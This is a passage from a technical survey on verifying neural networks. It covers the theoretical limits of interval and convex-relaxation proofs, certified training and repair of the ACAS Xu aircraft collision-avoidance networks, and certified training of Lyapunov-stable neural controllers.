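Baader and colleagues say that they offer no training method. Their construction starts from f, so using it requires already having an accurate and robust classifier. It is also far too large to use in practice. For CIFAR-10 images, even a grid with only two cells along each of the 3,072 axes contains 3^3072 boxes, a number with almost 1,500 digits, and each box might need its own bump.

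Other constructions may be smaller, but Wang and colleagues showed that finding one is hard in general. Suppose an efficient program could convert any network into one that computes nearly the same function and has interval bounds within δ of the true range. A single interval pass through the converted network would then reveal the original network's range to within δ. For networks with outputs between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues proved that finding this range is NP-hard for every δ below 1/2. They encode a 3-SAT formula as a network whose maximum is above 1/2 + δ if the formula has a solution and at most 1/2 − δ if it has none. (With δ = 1/2 the problem is trivial, because 1/2 is always a good enough answer.)

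Unless P equals NP, no efficient program can convert every network, although networks trained on images may be easier to convert.

### Three points that defeat interval proofs

In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved an impossibility result for a one-dimensional dataset of three points. The points −2 and 2 are in the negative class, and 0 is in the positive class. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so their boxes do not touch at any radius below 1. The function 1 − |x| has the correct sign throughout these boxes, and a ReLU network with two neurons can compute it. But no ReLU network of any size or architecture has interval proofs for all three points at every radius below 1.

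This follows from a theorem about non-invertible networks, which give the same output for different inputs. For a single input, if a network outputs v at both a and b, then there is a smaller interval [c, d], with a < c ≤ d < b, whose interval bounds contain v, even if the network never outputs v between a and b.

In the three-point dataset, a network that is correct at every radius below 1 must be negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right. Because the network is continuous, its output is 0 at −1 and, by the same argument, at 1. The theorem gives an interval [c, d] strictly between −1 and 1 for which the interval bounds on the output contain 0. Some box around the point 0 with a radius below 1 contains [c, d], and enlarging a box never tightens its interval bounds. The output bounds for this box therefore also contain 0, so they cannot prove that the output is positive.

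The two-neuron network shows how this happens:

y = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

Over [−r, r], the true minimum is 1 − r. Interval propagation gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r because it allows both neurons to equal r at once, although they are never active at the same time. The proof therefore works only for radii below 0.5.

A network with a flat top does better. Choose s between 0 and 1, let k = 1/(1 − s), and let

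y = 1 − k · ReLU(x − s) − k · ReLU(−x − s).

The output is 1 between −s and s, then falls to 0 at −1 and 1. Interval bounds now prove the middle point robust for every radius below (1 + s)/2 and still prove the outer points robust for every radius below 1.

| s | Slope k | Middle point provable for radii below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 |

For any radius below 1, some network of this kind is provable, but no single network is provable at all of them. The positive and negative theorems are therefore consistent. The positive theorem lets us fix δ first and then choose the network. At radius r, the function 1 − |x| is at least 1 − r, so any δ below 1 − r is small enough. As r approaches 1, this bound approaches zero, so no positive δ is small enough for every radius below 1.

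Mirman and colleagues also proved a limit that holds at a fixed radius, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Their dataset consists of the points 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly −1 or 1 at each point. If the dataset has at least 2/α + 5 points (rounded up), no such network has interval proofs at radius α for all of them. For α = 0.5, the limit applies from nine points on. A network with one hidden layer can still classify any such dataset robustly, but without an interval proof.

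Once a ReLU neuron turns on, it stays on for all points further along in the same direction. To make the output rise and fall repeatedly, neurons that turn on further along have to cancel the slopes of earlier ones. The interval widths still add up when the slopes cancel, and a network with one hidden layer has no further ReLU layer to clip the result.

### Which functions a linear relaxation can bound exactly

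Linear relaxations can handle the three points. Over [−r, r], the chords above the two neurons of 1 − |x| are (x + r)/2 and (r − x)/2. They add up to r, so the lower bound on y is 1 − r, which is exact.

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows which functions each relaxation can bound exactly. Here, a function is exactly bounded if some ReLU network computes it and the relaxation gives that network's true minimum and maximum on every box. The table covers piecewise linear functions of one input. The triangle relaxation uses the chord and both lower lines, ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z, and is the tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately.

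| Relaxation | Only rising or only falling | Convex | Any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | not all | not all |
| CROWN with a fixed lower slope | yes | yes | left open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | left open |
| Several neurons together | yes | yes | yes |

Interval bounds can be exact for a rising function because a network can build it from clipped ramps that all reach their lowest value at the left end of the box and their highest at the right. They cannot be exact on every box for |x|, which falls and then rises.

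With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails on a very simple function, the larger of two numbers. It needs only one ReLU:

max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2).

Consider max(x1, x2), written as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs in [0, 1]. The chord above the ReLU is (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, so the upper bound on the output is (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues proved that every ReLU network for this function has loose bounds on some box. In a small region around some point with x1 = x2, each neuron is either stable or switches exactly where the two inputs are equal. A network with a single ReLU can replace the whole network there without loosening the bounds, and it has the same error as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2).

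They found this surprising because the exact range is easy to compute another way. The larger of two numbers never decreases when an input grows, so evaluating it at two corners of the box gives the exact range. The result does not mean that a classifier has to lose accuracy, because by the 2019 theorem some network approximates the function as closely as desired and has interval bounds that are just as close.

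### Relaxing several neurons together

Multi-neuron relaxations, like the one in MN-BaB, can link a neuron to other values in its layer. In the example, h = ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most 1 − x2 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. Adding x2 to both sides gives the exact upper bound of 1 on the output, h + x2. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) uses this example and extends it to the maximum of any number of inputs by comparing them one at a time.

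But they also proved that these relaxations fail on some networks, even if they link all the neurons in a layer in the best possible way. Let x range over [−1, 1], and let the first layer compute

u1 = ReLU(x + 1), u2 = ReLU(x).

As x increases, the point (u1, u2) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 0.5|, which is at least 0.5 everywhere on this path. A convex relaxation that contains both ends of the path must also contain the midpoint between them, (1, 0.5), where the expression is 0. No input produces this point, but the relaxation's lower bound is still at most 0 because it includes the point. Scaling up the output weights can make the error as large as desired.

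Relaxing several layers together does not solve the problem unless the relaxation covers the whole network. For any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, Mao and colleagues separate two parts of the network with extra layers that pass their values on unchanged, adding enough of them that no constraint can link the two parts. They verified their proofs in Lean, a computer proof checker.

They also show that rewriting a network can make its bounds exact on a given input set. The rewrite adds neurons that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum, which must be known in advance, so it is no use as a verifier. Exactness on one input set is also a weaker requirement than exactness on every box, since the same clipping would make plain interval bounds exact on any one box. The example of computing the larger of two numbers is better evidence for multi-neuron relaxations, because their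 bounds are exact there on every box without clipping.

### Networks in floating-point arithmetic

All these theorems assume exact real numbers, and some of the constructions need weights too large for a computer to store. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, proved a version for floating-point arithmetic that is stronger in several ways. It covers any function on inputs between −1 and 1, continuous or not, once its outputs are rounded to floating-point numbers. For each such function, there is a floating-point network whose interval bounds equal the rounded function's minimum and maximum on every box, with no tolerance δ.

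This is possible because a computer can represent only finitely many numbers. In the three-point example, there is a largest floating-point radius below 1, so a network does not have to handle radii arbitrarily close to 1. The output can also jump from negative to positive between neighbouring inputs without passing through 0. The theorem allows almost any activation function. It holds even for the identity, because rounding makes the affine layers nonlinear.

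The theorem assumes a fixed rounding rule and a fixed order of addition, which a deployed system may not follow.

### What is left to training

Neither of Mirman and colleagues' results applies to the benchmarks, although they present them as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. The three-point theorem requires proofs at every radius up to the one where the boxes touch, while a benchmark uses a single fixed radius. The other result covers a fixed radius, but only for networks with one hidden layer, and CNN7 has six.

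Representation alone therefore does not explain the gap, but a network of practical size might still be too small. In 2019, Baader and colleagues concluded that if training fails to find an accurate and provable network, either the network lacks capacity or the optimiser has failed. None of these theorems gives a useful estimate of how large the network must be for CIFAR-10, so we don't know whether suitable weights exist for CNN7.

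Learning from limited data is a further difficulty. If no two test images with different labels are within 2ε of each other, their boxes are separate, and some continuous function labels every box correctly. The theorem of Wang and colleagues then implies that a network with 100% certified accuracy on the test set exists, but training has to find a good network without seeing those images.

The hBox experiments described earlier are direct evidence that the optimiser fails with relaxations tighter than intervals. Baader and colleagues expect tighter relaxations to produce better networks if researchers can overcome such problems, because these relaxations give tight bounds for more networks. For example, each ReLU in their construction for a convex function of one input can face left or right, so the number of possible choices grows exponentially with the number of bends. The triangle relaxation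 gives exact bounds for all these choices, while CROWN with a flat lower line does so for only one.

Mao and colleagues suggest training with multi-neuron relaxations, which researchers have so far used only for verification. These relaxations take even more computation than CROWN, and their training loss might have the same jumps and bends.

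## Aircraft collision avoidance networks

On the image benchmarks, every requirement comes from a labelled example, whose label must not change within a small box around the image. Engineers can also write requirements directly from what they know about a system. The standard test case for such requirements is a set of networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu tracks a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, and advises its own aircraft whether to turn.

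### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu looks up its advice in a large table, which its designers computed in advance by weighing the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts. The table takes more than 2 GB, and there is concern that certified avionics hardware lacks the memory for it. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early prototype with 45 networks that together need less than 3 MB.

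Each network has five inputs:

- the distance to the intruder, in feet
- the direction of the intruder, as an angle from the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed, in feet per second
- the intruder's speed.

Two more quantities determine which network to use: the previous advisory, with five options, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, with nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. Every network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and scores five advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second).

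### Ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks should have, and tried to prove them with Reluplex, an early complete verifier.

| | Situation | Requirement | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score of "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts |
| 2 | Same as 1 | "Clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
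| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | "Clear of conflict" is not the best advisory | 42 | all proved |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly | Same as 3 | 42 | all proved |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | proved |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away | Clear of conflict | 1 | proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | timeout |
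| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | violated |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 | proved |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | 1 | proved |

Written out in full, property 2 is:

if distance ≥ 55,947.691, own speed ≥ 1,145 and intruder speed ≤ 60, then "clear of conflict" does not have the highest score.

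The networks accept distances up to 60,760 feet and own speeds up to 1,200 feet per second, so the property confines three inputs to between 5% and 8% of their ranges. It does not restrict either angle, so the intruder can be anywhere in a ring of about 160 square kilometres around the aircraft, flying in any direction. Property 7 covers every input that its network accepts. For comparison, an image box with a radius of 2/255 lets each colour value vary over less than 2% of its range.

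The output condition also differs from image robustness, which requires the true class to rank above every other class. Property 2 only requires "clear of conflict" to rank above at least one of the four turns, so it joins its inequalities with "or". It doesn't specify the correct advisory, so the network still has to learn that from data.

The Reluplex runs took about 244 hours in total. The 2026 verification competition still includes these networks, but Ladner and colleagues allow 116 seconds for each of 186 problems.

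Property 8 exposed a real error, an input for which the network disagrees with the table. The 35 violations of property 2 are less serious because they reflect the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behavior was later judged acceptable. Later papers still count 36 of the 45 networks as unsafe, nearly all because of property 2.

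### Training until the proof succeeds

*ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) trains networks to meet such properties and obtains the proof during training. Its correctness loss measures how far an output is from the nearest output that the requirement permits. For a region of inputs, the loss is the largest such distance among all the outputs that the verifier's bounds allow. If the requirement is y ≤ 2.5, the loss is the amount by which the upper bound on y exceeds 2.5, or zero if it doesn't. ART takes the largest of the separate distances for requirements joined by "and", and the smallest for those joined by "or".

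The bounds are loose over a large region, so ART splits the region. For example, in the small network y = h1 + h2, with x1 and x2 in [−1, 1], interval bounds give y ≤ 4 and the loss is 1.5. Splitting the range of x1 doesn't help, because the part next to x1 = 1 still has a bound of 4. But halving the range of x2 lowers the bound to 3, and cutting that range into quarters lowers the bound to 2.5, which proves the requirement without changing the weights.

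Splitting the square into strips also gives training a wider range of weights that can be verified. If a trainable weight a multiplies the output, intervals over the whole square prove the requirement only for a up to 0.625. Four strips raise this limit to 1, and as the strips get narrower, it approaches the exact value of 1.25.

ART repeats these steps:

- Add up the correctness losses of all regions, and compute the ordinary loss on labelled data.
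- If the correctness loss is zero and the ordinary loss is low enough, stop and return the current weights.
- Otherwise, change the weights by a gradient step on the sum of the two losses.
- Halve the regions with the largest correctness losses. For each one, choose the input to split by multiplying the gradient of the loss by the region's width in that direction.

When ART meets its stopping condition, the network is proven to satisfy the property, because the bounds are sound, the training regions together cover every input the property covers, and ART returns the weights it has just checked. No unseen inputs remain to be verified, unlike in image classification, where the test images must still be verified even if the verified loss on the training images is almost zero.

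Lin and colleagues computed the bounds with DeepPoly, a linear relaxation mathematically identical to CROWN, and used up to 5,000 regions before the first weight update. The original training data is not public, so they drew 10,000 training points and 5,000 test points uniformly from the input space and labelled them with the original networks. They trained the 36 unsafe networks, and also the nine safe ones to see what drawbacks ART has when a network needs no repair.

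| Networks | Splitting | Proved safe | Mean accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 unsafe | yes | 100% | 96.10% | 90.38% |
| 36 unsafe | no | 94.44% | 94.45% | 87.88% |
| 9 safe | yes | 100% | 96.25% | 93.82% |
| 9 safe | no | 88.89% | 94.29% | 86.32% |

Splitting improved both safety and accuracy, and raised the average training time only from 58 to 69 seconds per network. The original networks supplied the labels, so their accuracy is 100% by definition, and ART lowers it by about four percentage points. Accuracy drops almost as much for the nine safe networks as for the others. Those nine already met their requirements, so the drop must come from making the bounds tight enough for a proof, or from retraining on a fairly small sample.

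ART may never reach zero loss. On another dataset, a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide has to meet 500 robustness requirements around individual inputs. The original network met 328 of them. After 100 epochs of ART, the network provably met 481, but its accuracy had fallen from 99.87% to 96.83%.

### Correcting the output at run time

Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, leave the weights alone and add a final layer that corrects unsafe outputs. Their method handles requirements on the order of the scores, which covers nine of the ten properties. (Property 1 limits the value of a score, so they leave it out.)

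For each input, the layer checks which properties apply. If the scores already satisfy them, it leaves the scores unchanged. Otherwise it looks for an order of the advisories that satisfies all of them, preferring one that keeps the network's top choice, and rearranges the scores to match. If the properties contradict each other at that input, it returns no answer.

Leino and colleagues reverse the scoring so that the highest score is best. In their example for property 2, the network gives 100 to "clear of conflict" and 900, 300, 140 and 500 to the four turns. "Clear of conflict" has the lowest score, which violates the property. The layer reorders the same five scores, giving 300 to "clear of conflict" and 900, 140, 100 and 500 to the turns. The turn with 900 is still the best advisory.

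They proved that the corrected network satisfies the properties whenever that is possible, and that it keeps the original network's top choice unless the properties rule that choice out. All 45 networks became safe and kept 100% accuracy on the test points that Lin and colleagues had created. This is a weak test of accuracy, because no test point had a violation that required a different top choice. For property 2, such a violation cannot occur, since the layer can always move "clear of conflict" up from last place without changing the top choice.

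The lower places matter because ACAS Xu cannot determine exact positions and speeds, so it averages the scores over several possible states and picks the advisory with the best average. A guarantee that holds for every state may not hold for the average. Suppose two states are equally likely, and "clear of conflict" scores 1 in both. Weak left scores 0 in the first state and 10 in the second, weak right does the opposite, and the strong turns always score 10. "Clear of conflict" is not the worst in either state, but its average of 1 is the lowest of all.

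Leino and colleagues say that ART lowers accuracy by nearly six percentage points, listing mean accuracies of 94.4% and 94.3%. These figures match Lin and colleagues' results for ART without splitting, which left some networks not proven safe. The full method, which includes splitting, made all 45 networks safe and lowered accuracy by about four points.

The correction layer needs no training, but it adds 0.26 milliseconds to each prediction on a graphics processor, which makes an ACAS Xu prediction up to eight times slower. The delay hardly depends on network size, and was 0.82 milliseconds for an image classifier with 24 million parameters.

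A run-time layer cannot replace certified training for every requirement, because it has to detect a violation from a single input and its output. It can enforce robustness around images chosen in advance. For a new image, it would have to compare the outputs for all inputs in the surrounding box, which is the same problem a verifier has to solve.

### Agreement with the table

Accuracy in these experiments means agreement with the original networks, which may themselves be poor copies of the lookup table. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables on 92% to 99% of the states where the tables give "clear of conflict", but on only 57% to 70% of the states where they require a turn. Some of the disagreement may come from different versions of the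 system, since the networks imitate an early table with nine values for the time to loss of vertical separation, and the newer tables have ten.

In most of the input space the correct advisory is not to turn, so a uniform test sample contains few of the states where advice matters most. ART's average accuracy drop of four points could therefore hide a much larger drop in the states that require a turn. Lin and colleagues do not report accuracy for each advisory.

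Boniol and colleagues store the table's decisions as a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no questions that shares repeated parts. The diagram exactly reproduces the chosen advisory for every state in the table, but leaves out the scores that ACAS Xu would need for averaging. A compromise called a safety net keeps the network but stores table entries for regions where the network is unreliable. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), the system checks the stored regions first and runs the network only if the input lies outside them.

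### Repair by counterexamples

Another way to fix an unsafe network is counterexample-guided repair, which Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) describe in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*. A verifier looks for an input that violates the property. An optimiser then adjusts the weights so that the network behaves correctly on every counterexample found so far, while keeping its performance as high as possible. These steps repeat until the verifier proves that no counterexample is left.

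If this repair loop finishes, the network is proved safe, but the loop might run forever, with each repair creating a new violation. Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop terminates for linear models and for a single ReLU neuron. They also showed that it can fail to terminate for ReLU networks if the property covers an unbounded set of inputs. The ACAS Xu properties cover bounded sets, and whether the loop always terminates for those is still unknown.

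In practice, the loop can repair ACAS Xu networks. Boetius and colleagues compared verifiers that stop at the first counterexample with verifiers that search for the worst one. Using the worst counterexamples often reduced the number of repair rounds, but finding them took so long that stopping early was consistently faster.

Lin and colleagues had less success when they trained eight of the networks on counterexamples from a verifier. Most still violated their properties after 20 epochs, by which point progress had stopped. But they only added a penalty to the loss for each counterexample, whereas the repair loop doesn't continue until the network is correct on all of them.

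### Why five inputs help

With 5,000 regions, ART can split each of the five inputs into five or six pieces, but an image with thousands of pixels has far too many dimensions to split this way. The networks are also small, with 300 hidden neurons, while the largest CIFAR-10 network of Gowal and colleagues has about 230,000.

The inputs also have a physical meaning, so an engineer can write requirements as limits on their values. For example, three limits on distance and speed define "distant and much slower". Image requirements have to start from individual labelled pictures, because nobody can define "a picture of a cat" by limits on pixel values.

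With so few inputs, a verifier can even ignore what happens inside the network. If the system rounds its inputs to a grid before running the network, only finitely many input combinations remain, and a computer can try them all. This method works for any kind of network, and *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) builds on it.

### Safety over time

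The ten properties describe single decisions, and a network could satisfy them all and still let the aircraft collide. Property 3, for example, forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and the aircraft are flying towards each other at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second. They will meet in less than a second. In that time, even a strong turn moves the aircraft less than 30 feet sideways. If both are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises, which counts as a near mid-air collision. Reluplex proved property 3 for all 42 networks it applies to, but safety depends on the advice the networks gave many seconds earlier.

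In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) call these properties "only sanity checks". A proof of safety has to include the motion of both aircraft, because each advisory changes the next input. Verification that includes this motion is called closed-loop verification.

Bak and Tran worked backwards from all near mid-air collisions, which they divided into small sets of positions, headings and speeds. For each set, they computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and kept only the states in which the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the collision. They repeated this second by second. If no earlier states remain, the collision cannot happen. If the path backwards reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, the networks can steer the aircraft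 from a safe start into a collision.

To make this feasible, they rounded the states before passing them to the networks, then refined the rounding whenever they found a collision. They eventually found collisions that occurred with the original networks and unrounded inputs. They generously assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory, and an intruder flying straight at a constant speed. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they could prove the rounded system safe.

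Julian and Kochenderfer proved safety for similar networks that they had trained for two simplified open-source systems. Their horizontal system fixes the speeds of both aircraft, so each network has three inputs, but it lets the intruder turn by up to one degree per second. They bounded the networks' outputs with a verifier and calculated every position the aircraft could reach. The method can also allow for sensor errors and pilots who respond slowly.

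Closed-loop safety can sometimes be ensured by requirements on single decisions. Julian and Kochenderfer cite earlier work that used the aircraft's dynamics to derive input-output properties that do guarantee safety over time. Such properties would be better targets for a method like ART than the original ten.

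## Controllers that must be stable over a whole region

The ACAS Xu properties limit single decisions, and proving that the aircraft stay apart required following their motion second by second. A system is stable around a target state if it settles there after starting elsewhere, as a drone should return to hovering after a push. Stability concerns the system's whole future, but a condition on a single time step can be enough to prove it. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound*, Shi, Hsieh and Zhang (2024) train neural controllers whose stability a verifier can prove for every starting state in a region. Their method, CT-BaB, trains on certified bounds over boxes of states, while earlier methods trained on individual states where the controller had failed.

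### A quantity that falls at every step

The state x lists the numbers that describe the system, such as a drone's position, tilt and speeds. At each time step, the controller looks at x and chooses an action u(x), such as the thrust of each rotor. The dynamics f then determine the next state:

x′ = f(x, u(x)).

A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number that behaves like energy. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and the controller has to make it fall at every step:

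V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x).

With κ = 0.1, each step removes at least a tenth of V, so less than 1% is left after 44 steps. Since V is close to zero only near the target, the state must approach the target.

Suppose the state is a single number x with x′ = x + 0.1·u, and the controller sets u = −x. The next state is then 0.9·x. With V(x) = x², each step multiplies V by 0.81, which satisfies the condition for κ = 0.1. This example is a simpler version of one in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024). CT-BaB uses that paper's formulation.

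Most real controllers can stabilise a system only from some states. A weak motor, for instance, may not be able to stop a pendulum that is falling fast. Yang and colleagues therefore choose a box B of states and a threshold ρ, and try to prove stability for the region S of all states in B with V(x) < ρ. From every state in S, V must fall and the next state must still be in B. The next state is then also in S, so the same argument applies at every later step.

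CT-BaB combines these conditions into one violation function:

g(x) = min{ρ − V(x), ReLU(V(x′) − (1 − κ)·V(x)) + exit(x)},

where exit(x) adds up how far x′ lies outside B in each dimension. The requirement is g(x) ≤ 0 for every x in B. The minimum works as an "or": either the state is outside S, or V falls far enough and the next state stays in B.

This has the same form as an image specification, but a single evaluation of g runs the controller, the dynamics and two copies of V. The auto_LiRPA library can bound the whole calculation, including the sines and cosines in the dynamics. The networks are tiny, with eight neurons in each hidden layer of the controller. For the larger systems, V is a quadratic function with a trainable matrix R:

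V(x) = (x − x*)ᵀ (εI + RᵀR) (x − x*),

where x* is the target, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. This V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere for any R, so the verifier only has to check that V falls and that the state stays in B.

### Training on counterexamples

The usual way to train such controllers is counterexample-guided training. In the version by Yang and colleagues, PGD searches B for states with a large violation and adds them to a collection. Gradient steps then change the controller and V to reduce the violations in the collection, and the search starts again. Earlier methods used a slow solver for each search, but Yang and colleagues run the verifier only after training.

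Their definition of S also made the problem easier. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout B, then certified the largest region of the form V(x) < c that fitted inside B. In the two-dimensional version of the example, B is a square with sides of length 2, and those methods certify only the circle inside it. The new definition makes it possible to certify the whole square, which has 27% more area. For a drone moving in a vertical plane (the 2D quadrotor), PGD always found counterexamples when training required V to fall throughout B, but training succeeded when V had to fall only inside S.

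Like adversarial training on images, this method does little to make the final proof easy. Yang and colleagues penalise large weights to help the verifier, but verification still took 1.1 hours for the 2D quadrotor and 8.9 hours for a harder version in which the controller receives only simulated lidar distances.

### Why one bound is too loose

CT-BaB adds certified bounds to the loss, but a single bound over all of B would be useless. In the one-dimensional example, the verifier has to show that

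0.81·x² − 0.9·x² ≤ 0 for every x in [−1, 1].

Interval arithmetic treats the two squares as unrelated and lets each vary from 0 to 1, so its upper bound is 0.81. Linear bounds do no better, because the chord above x² over this range of x is the constant 1. The controller works from every state, but a loss based on this bound would keep changing it.

Using smaller boxes solves most of the problem. On a box [a, b] with a > 0, interval bounds prove the condition if b is at most 1.05 times a. Linear bounds that use the chord as the upper bound on x² and the tangent at the box's midpoint as the lower bound prove it if b is at most 1.63 times a. Covering the states from 0.01 to 1 takes 88 boxes with interval bounds and 10 with linear bounds.

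Neither method can prove the condition on a box that contains 0, however small, because the required decrease shrinks as fast as the error in the bound. Researchers often leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, point out that the proof may then show that the system stays close to the target, but it does not show that the system converges to it.

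### Boxes as training data

In image classification, each training example is a picture. In CT-BaB, each training example is a box of states, and together the boxes cover B. Training works as follows:

- Cut B into an initial set of boxes, 46,336 for the 2D quadrotor.
- For each box in a batch of 30,000, compute an upper bound on g, with intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the rest. Penalise bounds above zero.
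- Run ten PGD steps in each box, and also penalise the violation at the worst state found.
- Update the controller and V together with a gradient step.
- After the first 100 updates, begin splitting boxes that still lack a proof. For each one, choose the dimension in which a split reduces the loss most.

ART splits its regions in a similar way, except that it uses a gradient to estimate which dimension to split.

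Splitting the longest side would be simpler, but it doesn't account for what makes the bound loose. In the small network used for ART, both inputs had the same range, yet only splitting x2 tightened the bound. In an early version of their paper, Shi and colleagues tested longest-side splitting on the 2D quadrotor, as well as a large fixed set of boxes with no splitting during training. Neither produced a controller that the verifier could prove stable, and the region S became very small both times.

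After training, α,β-CROWN would by default start verification from the whole of B and find its own splits. Shi and colleagues changed it to start from the final training boxes. In every system they tested, at least 94% of these boxes needed no further splitting. The verifier still recomputes the bounds for every box with the final weights.

### Keeping the region from shrinking

The requirement has a trivial solution. If V is at least ρ almost everywhere in B, then almost no state belongs to S, so g is at most zero almost everywhere even if the controller is useless.

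CT-BaB therefore needs an extra loss term. CT-BaB fixes ρ at 1, draws random states from B, and measures the share with V below ρ. If that share is under a chosen target, the term penalises the states where V is too high, which pushes more of them into S. The target is 10% for the larger systems and 60% to 90% for the pendulum and path-tracking systems. It is the only setting that Shi and colleagues tuned separately for each system. Yang and colleagues instead pick states that S should contain, guided by a classical controller, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR).

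Training does not always reach the target, because the extra term competes with the loss on violations. For the 2D quadrotor, the certified region fills only about 1% of B.

### Results against counterexample training

The table compares CT-BaB with the counterexample-guided method of Yang and colleagues. Region size is a volume in the units of the state variables. The last column divides the volume of CT-BaB's certified region by the volume of the box B it was trained on.

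| System | State variables | Verification, Yang and colleagues | Verification, CT-BaB | Region, Yang and colleagues | Region, CT-BaB | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 239 | 505 | 88% |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 25 s | 2.2 s | 187 | 458 | 79% |
| Pendulum, only angle measured | 4 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 6.26 | 12.23 | 52% |
| Path tracking, wide steering limit | 2 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 18.3 | 20.8 | 58% |
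| Path tracking, narrow steering limit | 2 | 34 s | 3.6 s | 10.5 | 14.0 | 39% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | – | 2.7 s | – | 1.35 | 8% |
| Aircraft with vertical take-off | 6 | – | 16 s | – | 47.0 | 0.9% |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 3.29 | 54.4 | 1.0% |
| 2D quadrotor, lidar only | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 6.7 · 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 · 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% |

For the 2D quadrotor, the region is 16 times larger by volume and verification is about 80 times faster. With lidar only, the region is 164 times larger and verification is about 11 times faster. Because volume multiplies over all dimensions, the regions are on average only about 1.6 and 1.9 times as wide in each dimension.

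Verification is fast partly because it reuses the training boxes. Without them, it took 144 seconds for the 2D quadrotor and did not finish within 12 hours for the lidar version. But 144 seconds is still far below 1.1 hours, so training on bounds also made the controller easier to verify.

CT-BaB moves some of the work from verification to training. For the 2D quadrotor, training took 1.5 hours, compared with 8 minutes for counterexample-guided training. The total time rose slightly, from 1.24 to 1.51 hours. For the lidar version, the total fell from 9.0 to 2.8 hours. On the pendulum with a strong motor, CT-BaB was faster in both training and verification.

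Training also starts from random weights, whereas the counterexample-guided methods usually start by imitating an LQR controller.

An independent comparison is less favourable to CT-BaB. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) ran the first version of CT-BaB and Yang and colleagues' method with five random seeds each. The table gives the share of successful runs and the average region size.

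| System | Success, Yang and colleagues | Region | Success, CT-BaB | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 100% | 70.6 | 80% | 487.5 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 60% | 217.3 | 40% | 306.3 |
| Path tracking, wide steering limit | 100% | 24.1 | 60% | 15.3 |
| Path tracking, narrow steering limit | 100% | 14.9 | 100% | 12.5 |
| 2D quadrotor | 100% | 2.3 | 80% | 44.5 |

For the 2D quadrotor, success means only that a strong attack found no violation. CT-BaB still had much larger regions on the pendulum and the quadrotor, but it failed more often. On path tracking, its regions were smaller on average. The final version of CT-BaB may be more reliable, but Shi and colleagues report only one result for each system.

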